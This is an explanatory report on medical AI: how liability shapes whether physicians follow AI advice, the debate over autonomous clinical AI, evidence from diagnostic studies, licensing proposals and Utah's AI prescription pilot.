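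Tacconelli and colleagues describe accepting and rejecting non-standard advice as statistically equivalent. But for German physicians, the true advantage of accepting it could be as large as 0.67 points, almost as much as the 0.72 points that physicians lost by rejecting standard advice. German experts might therefore favour physicians who follow AI even when its advice departs from normal care.

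The US result replicates a 2021 finding that used the same case, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But it covers only one kind of treatment, and participants read a short description online without hearing lawyers or discussing the case with other jurors. Average ratings were above the midpoint of the scale in every group, so most of the differences are between decisions that participants generally considered reasonable.

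### How liability may change care

These experiments suggest that a physician worried about a lawsuit should usually agree with the AI. Grayson Baird, a researcher on the radiology experiments, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Baird adds that the physician's caution then leads to anxiety and further tests for patients.

A simple calculation shows how this leads to over-testing. Suppose missing a thyroid cancer harms a patient as much as 20 unnecessary biopsies. A biopsy is then worthwhile if the chance of cancer is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. If fear of a lawsuit makes a missed cancer seem twice as bad to the physician, the threshold falls to 1 in 41, or about 2.4%. The physician would then biopsy all of 100 flagged nodules that each have a 3% chance of cancer. On average, this means 97 unnecessary biopsies to find three cancers,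 although missing those cancers would harm patients only as much as 60 unnecessary biopsies.

Physicians may also avoid AI when they most need it. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) describes a mathematical model by Tinglong Dai and colleagues in which physicians overuse AI when they expect it to agree with them. When they are unsure, they can learn more from it, but consulting it creates a recommendation that a patient's lawyer could later use against them.

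This option may not stay safe for long. According to Physicians Practice (2026), the law professor Sara Gerke said on a podcast that AI "could eventually redefine the standard of care". Physicians could then be blamed for not using it.

Liability for bias can have similarly mixed effects. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models an AI that is less accurate for one group of patients. When liability is low, physicians use the AI too often for that group because they get paid for using it. When liability is moderate, they fear lawsuits and use it too little. When liability is high, the developer supplies an AI that is equally accurate for everyone, but physicians then overuse it again because the legal risk has fallen. Raising liability can therefore produce a fairer AI, but a small increase may only widen the difference in how often physicians use it for each group.

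Evidence from practising physicians is limited. Ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) still saw their own judgement as the best protection for patients and themselves, but worried that they or their colleagues would defer to AI in a busy hospital.

### Moving responsibility to hospitals and developers

Many reformers, including Abulibdeh and colleagues, want hospitals and developers to bear more of the liability. One argument is that developers can fix an AI's faults but may have too little financial reason to do so.

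Suppose a fault in an AI will cause 50 injuries, each with damages of $100,000, for a total of $5 million, and fixing it would cost the developer $1 million. If physicians and hospitals pay 90% of the damages, the developer pays $500,000 and saves money by leaving the fault in place. Fixing the fault becomes cheaper for the developer once its share of the damages exceeds 20%.

If the developer paid for every injury, hospitals would have less financial reason to give clinicians time for review or to stop using a tool that works badly on their patients. In *Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions*, Chopard and Musy (2025) model this problem, assuming that both the developer and the user can take care to prevent harm. They compare strict liability, where a party pays for harm even if it was careful, with negligence, where it pays only if it was careless, and with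 mixtures of the two. A mixed rule could, for example, hold the developer strictly liable and make the hospital pay if it ignored known problems.

Strict liability for organisations also has legal and practical drawbacks. In *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, Sie objects that it stretches injury law beyond its proper principles. Sie also discusses no-fault compensation, which pays injured patients without proof that anyone was careless. This would help patients who cannot tell whether the physician or the AI caused the harm. However, a fund that charged every developer the same amount would give them no reason to make their AI safer. Under strict liability, a poor clinic that could not afford the insurance might also give up a useful tool, harming patients with no other access to a specialist.

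Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, argues that the best liability rule depends on what can be proved from the medical record. If the record can be used to distinguish the AI's errors from the natural course of the disease and from a patient's failure to follow advice, courts can hold the AI's maker fully responsible for its errors. If not, other rules may work better, including a "safe harbour" that protects anyone who followed a set procedure.

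Developers also help design that record, and Chan warns that they may design it to protect themselves. Chan studies AI that acts as the doctor, but the same tactic could work when a physician makes the decision. For example, a developer could add "cancer cannot be excluded" to the report on every nodule. If a patient later turned out to have cancer, the record would show that the software had warned of it and the physician had dismissed the warning.

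## Should some clinical tasks go to AI alone?

Most rules on medical AI assume that a clinician makes the final decision. In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published an argument that this will soon make some care worse. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, reason roughly as follows:

1. LLMs already match or outperform physicians at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
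2. Where AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, it is also better than the two together, so a human who corrects the AI will probably lower its performance.
3. AI's lead will probably grow, because AI is improving quickly and physicians may lose skills by relying on it.
4. AI alone may therefore give better care than physicians with AI, and will probably be ready for real use in some workflows by 2030.

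Ezekiel Emanuel is a bioethicist and former White House health adviser. His co-authors are Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow; Neal Khosla, who runs the AI clinic company Curai Health; and Vinod Khosla, an investor. Their article is an opinion piece that draws on research published since January 2024 and reports no new experiment. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

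The argument also needs an assumption that is not on the list, that doing these tasks better makes patients healthier.

### How AI alone compares with physicians

Much of the evidence on how well AI talks to patients comes from Google's AMIE, an LLM system built for medical conversations. Tu and colleagues (2025) had AMIE and 20 primary care physicians hold text chats with actors playing patients in 159 scenarios. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), which tabulates such studies, reports that AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct 78% of the time, compared with 66% for the physicians. Physicians judging the conversations rated AMIE's questions about the main complaint favourably in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for the primary care physicians, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

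Text chat suits an LLM better than it suits a physician who normally sees and examines the patient, so the gap in conversation ratings probably overstates AMIE's advantage in a clinic. Actors also answer from a script, whereas a real patient may forget a medicine, play down their drinking or describe chest pain as indigestion.

Later versions of AMIE addressed other limits of the first study. One version could interpret skin photographs, heart tracings and clinical documents, and it listed the correct diagnosis in its top three 80% of the time, compared with 68% for 19 physicians. Another version managed patients over several visits in 100 scenarios, and its overall plan for the first visit was appropriate in 95% of them, compared with 72% for 21 physicians. Both studies still used text chat with actors playing patients.

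*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator, MAI-DxO, on harder cases. It turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into a step-by-step test. The system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only on request. Within MAI-DxO, a single LLM simulates a panel of five doctors who rank the possible diagnoses, choose tests, challenge the leading diagnosis, watch the cost and check for mistakes.

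In this 2025 version of the study, MAI-DxO diagnosed about 80% of cases correctly at an estimated cost of $2,400 per case. The 21 generalist physicians attempted the 56 most recent cases and diagnosed 19.9% correctly at about $3,000 per case. However, the researchers barred them from using search engines, LLMs or any other online source of medical information, partly because the answers were available online.

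The version published in Science in October 2026 also tested physicians who could use textbooks and online references. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that these physicians got 36% of cases right, compared with 22% for physicians without references and 83% for MAI-DxO. Access to references therefore narrowed MAI-DxO's lead from about 61 points to 47. That lead is still very large, but the physicians were generalists working alone on cases that would normally go to specialists or a team.

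MAI-DxO outperformed physicians on typical cases as well as rare diseases. On a set of more typical emergency department cases, it scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. Most of its accuracy comes from the underlying model. *MAI-DxO de Microsoft* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GPT-5 alone got 78.9% of the complex cases right, and that the panel added about 4 percentage points and cut about $3,000 from the estimated $8,400 cost per case.

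None of the complex cases involved a healthy patient, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about headaches and five have a dangerous cause. An AI that finds four of the five and sends 100 healthy people for scans might be worse for patients than a physician who finds three and sends 40. A test that included only the five sick patients would show the AI's extra diagnosis but not the 60 extra scans.

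The study closest to ordinary care tested OpenAI's model o1 in six experiments, one of which used the records of 76 real emergency patients (Brodeur et al., Science, 2026). Using the information available at triage, when staff first assess a patient, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it for 51 patients (67.1%), compared with 42 (55.3%) for physicians. Chance could explain this difference unless o1 and the physicians mostly succeeded on the same patients. The gap was much larger on written cases about patient management, where o1 scored 89% and physicians 34%.

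The records contained only text, so o1 could not see how ill a patient looked. An AI working alone would also have to itself collect the information.

Ferber and colleagues (Nature, 2026) tested an AI that searched a simulated hospital record and ordered procedures itself. On 311 past emergency cases, it was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for ten physicians. It requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, compared with 38.3% for the physicians, but still missed almost half. The cases covered only eight diagnoses.

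Other tests found weaknesses that an accuracy score can hide. In a study by Arya Rao and colleagues, described by HealthDay (2026), LLMs were good at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the alternatives to consider. M3 Global Research reports that the models tended to settle on one diagnosis too early, and that the researchers considered them unready for autonomous decisions. In a separate test of 31 LLMs on 100 real requests for specialist advice, the models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases.

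Few studies involve real patients. In a 2023 randomised trial described by Medical Economics, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Part of this benefit may come from the fact that the AI can change doses more often, since patients may wait weeks between appointments.

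There is strong evidence that AI matches or beats individual generalists at diagnosis from written information. The evidence is promising for treatment plans and much weaker for gathering information from real patients.

### Does a clinician make a better AI worse?

Emanuel and colleagues rely mainly on the pooled analysis of 106 experiments, in which people lowered the performance of AI that outperformed them. They also cite a review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians with AI did no better than AI alone. Emanuel told Southwick (2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*) that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce an error than to find one.

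There is an arithmetic case for giving a task to AI alone when the AI is very accurate. Suppose a clinician reviews 1,000 cases and corrects half of the AI's errors, but introduces an error each time they overrule a correct answer.

| AI's accuracy | AI errors | Errors the clinician corrects | Correct answers the clinician can overrule before review does net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 170 | 85 | 10.2% |
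| 95% | 50 | 25 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05% |

In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians kept a wrong answer in about 9% of the cases where the AI was right. At that rate, a clinician who caught half of the AI's errors would slightly raise the accuracy of an AI that scored as well as MAI-DxO did on complex cases, but would clearly lower the accuracy of one that was right 95% of the time.

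The table again counts every error equally, so it would penalise a clinician who prevented one fatal overdose but ordered five needless blood tests. The 99.9% figure is also hypothetical. None of the AI systems in these diagnostic comparisons came close, and a clinician has far more errors to find when the AI is wrong in one case in six.

Most of the experiments also gave a person the final say on every case, which is only one way to involve a clinician. An AI can instead act alone when it is confident and pass the rest to a clinician. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises a study of virtual urgent care because the AI was not confident enough to make a recommendation in 21% of cases, even though the researchers had chosen simple complaints. Holding back in uncertain cases could be a strength in an autonomous system, provided that a clinician is available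 for them and the AI's confident answers are reliable.

Emanuel and colleagues compare medicine to chess, where a computer beat the world champion in 1997 and an unaided human last beat a computer in 2005. By 2017, AI alone had overtaken the best teams of humans and computers. If human-AI teams kept their lead until shortly before then, people remained useful partners for about a decade after they could no longer win alone. Such a change is easier to detect in chess than in medicine, because both players can see the whole board and every game has a clear result, while a doctor may never learn whether a diagnosis was right.

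### Will AI's lead keep growing?

AI has improved quickly on these tests. In the 2025 version of Microsoft's study, GPT-4o diagnosed 49.3% of the complex cases and o3, a later model that reasons at length before answering, diagnosed 78.6%. GPT-5 scored about the same in the 2026 version, at 78.9%, but the test may have changed between versions. A score near 80% could also be close to the highest achievable, because some cases may be nearly impossible to solve from the information provided.

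Published results also lag behind the technology. epocrates notes that newer models have replaced GPT-4, o1-preview and o3, and that researchers often tested models without adapting them to the task. Emanuel and colleagues give this as a reason to set aside an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, since 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet they cite GPT-4's 92% score in the 2023 trial by Goh and colleagues. Treating the two differently has some logic, because a newer model will probably also beat physicians if an old one did, while an old model's failure is weak evidence about its successors. But following this rule means counting old successes and discarding old failures, which makes the average published result look better than it was.

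Deskilling is the other reason to expect AI's lead to grow, and the colonoscopy study from Poland suggests but does not prove that it happens. Deskilling would also make it riskier to rely on AI alone. Emanuel told Southwick that hospitals will still need skilled doctors who can work without AI during a power cut or cyberattack, and those doctors will need practice.

US regulators authorised autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease in 2018, so the forecast for 2030 is modest if "some workflows" includes narrow tasks like this. It is much more ambitious if it refers to an LLM that questions a patient, diagnoses the problem and prescribes treatment.

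### What critics and the authors say

The American College of Physicians says AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making". The American Medical Association takes a similar position. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asks in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* whether a patient with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room. Whyte also wrote that Emanuel "may be right about the tasks. But medicine is not a collection of tasks", according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*.

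Whyte's reply is a good reason to keep physicians in medicine, because someone has to weigh a treatment against what the patient wants, comfort a family or perform an operation, but it is a weaker reason to have a physician approve every diagnosis. If AI alone were better at choosing tests, a physician could leave that task to AI and spend more time with the patient.

*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* questions whether better performance means better health. Hospitals have spent decades measuring processes, such as whether doctors follow a guideline, and have found that improving them does not always help patients. Ranji's example is the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, in which clinicians with AI wrote better diagnoses and treatment plans but the rate of treatment failure did not clearly change.

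This is the most serious gap in the case for AI alone, but it affects the case for clinician review too. The Kenyan trial tested clinicians with AI, so its result isn't evidence against AI working alone. The clinicians also did not fully follow most of the AI's good advice, which Emanuel could cite in support of AI alone. Southwick reports a narrower objection from the cardiologist Eric Topol, that AI's superiority "remains unproven" because the studies did not take place in real medical practice.

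Robert Wachter, a physician who wrote the book *A Giant Leap*, expects physicians with AI to provide the best care and AI alone to become medicine's "economy class". Wachter could be right about average quality even if AI alone is better for particular tasks. The physician Vinay Prasad thinks it is entirely possible that AI alone will make some medical decisions better than most doctors, whether or not those doctors use AI.

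Critics have also attacked the authors' financial interests. Neal Khosla's company could benefit directly from looser rules on autonomous care, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both that company and OpenAI. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings, according to The Medical Republic. The publication also criticises JAMA's press release for calling the article a "peer-reviewed study". The financial interests justify checking how the authors chose their evidence, as with the analysis of 83 studies, but they do not make the trial results wrong. The AMA also has an interest, since it represents physicians whose work AI might replace.

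The paper acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulations, that LLMs can behave unpredictably when testers try to make them fail, and that a few recent studies found physicians equal to AI or better. One of these studies concerned an intermittent heart rhythm disorder, and others involved patients with unusual features. The paper also accepts that robots cannot yet perform surgery or deliver babies on their own. Emanuel told Southwick that unsettled rules on approval, liability and payment hold back the real-world studies that AI needs. Those rules exist partly because such studies are missing, so neither the studies nor a change in the rules is likely to come first without a deliberate exception, such as a supervised pilot.

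### Licences for AI

Despite their disagreement, Wachter and Emanuel worked with Alon Bergman on a way to allow such exceptions. Their paper, *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), appeared in JAMA in May and covers AI that makes care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. *Should Clinical AI Need a License to Practice Medicine?* (2026) describes its six steps for regulating these systems as strictly as physicians, in contrast to the FDA's one-time clearance of a device. Penn LDI, a health policy institute, says the framework builds on an earlier proposal to license and supervise AI like a human clinician. Bressman, Shachar and Stern made that proposal in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025).

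In some ways, a licence suits a general-purpose LLM better than device clearance. The FDA clears most devices for one narrow use, whereas a licence can cover a range of work, start with close supervision and be withdrawn. But an update can change an AI's abilities overnight, while a doctor's usually change slowly. A licensing board would therefore need to retest the AI after important updates and monitor its results continuously.

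Two groups have drafted model laws for US states to adopt. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would license AI by its role (informational or autonomous) and by the risk of the condition, from preventive to critical care. It would also forbid regulations that protect the economic interests of human clinicians. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* would make autonomous AI a new type of healthcare provider, with an advisory board and state-funded payment for its services. According to Axios, the FDA published a discussion paper in August 2026 on assessing devices that use generative AI much as physicians are assessed. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI prescribe without human approval.

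### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has gone further than any other US state. State and federal laws do not let AI handle prescriptions, but Utah waived those requirements for the Doctronic pilot, and the FDA signalled that it would not intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026). By July 2026, the state's medical board wanted the pilot halted (Constantin, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, 2026). The state continued it anyway, giving the shortage of clinicians as its reason (Yesil, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, 2026).

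Five months into the pilot, the final stage, in which an AI would renew prescriptions "without a doctor," as headlines put it, was still only a plan. The main safeguard, apart from limits on which drugs the AI can renew, is that human review decreases in stages.

If physicians find no serious errors in the first 250 renewals in a category of medication, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. Another 1,000 renewals in the same category without a serious error would lower that limit to 0.24%, which still allows up to 240 serious errors a year if the AI handles 100,000 renewals. The early checks can therefore catch an AI that is clearly unsafe, but they cannot establish that serious errors are rare enough for statewide use.

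### Which tasks suit AI alone?

Some tasks are much better suited to AI alone than others, as these four examples suggest.

| Task | Check on the AI's answer | Possible harm from an error | Chance to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for diabetic eye disease | A specialist examines patients the AI flags | Delayed treatment and loss of sight | The next screening |
| Adjusting insulin | The patient's blood sugar readings | Dangerously low blood sugar | Hours to days |
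| Renewing a prescription | A pharmacist may question it | Harm from a drug that no longer suits the patient | The next renewal or check-up |
| Assessing sudden chest pain | Blood tests and heart tracings | Death from a missed heart attack | Very little |

AI alone is safest when something other than a clinician's opinion can quickly reveal its mistakes. Blood sugar readings, for example, show whether an insulin dose was too high or too low. Eye screening has no such check for the patients the AI clears, so a health service needs to re-read a sample of their images and invite everyone back regularly.

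Deciding whether AI can do a task alone means weighing the harm from its errors against the harm from waiting for a clinician. Suppose an AI wrongly renews 20 prescriptions out of 1,000. A physician's review would cut that to 15, but the delay would leave 30 patients without their medicine for a while. Review prevents five wrong renewals and causes 30 gaps in treatment, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong renewal does more than six times as much harm as a gap. That may be true of a blood thinner whose dose depends on kidney function, but probably not of a steroid cream. A state could therefore require review for some drugs and drop it for others.

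Follow-up matters because some diagnoses become clear only with time. An AI that treats a cough as a viral infection can be reasonably safe if it contacts the patient a week later and refers them when the cough persists. The same advice from a chatbot that never contacts the patient again could delay a cancer diagnosis by months. Giving a task to AI alone therefore also requires deciding who will notice if the patient does not get better.

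Finally, the answer depends on whether a clinician is available. In a city hospital, where a patient with chest pain has a physician nearby, using AI alone would be justified only if it outperformed that physician working with AI. In a village several hours from the nearest doctor, the same AI might only need to recognise a possible heart attack and send for an ambulance sooner than the family would have.
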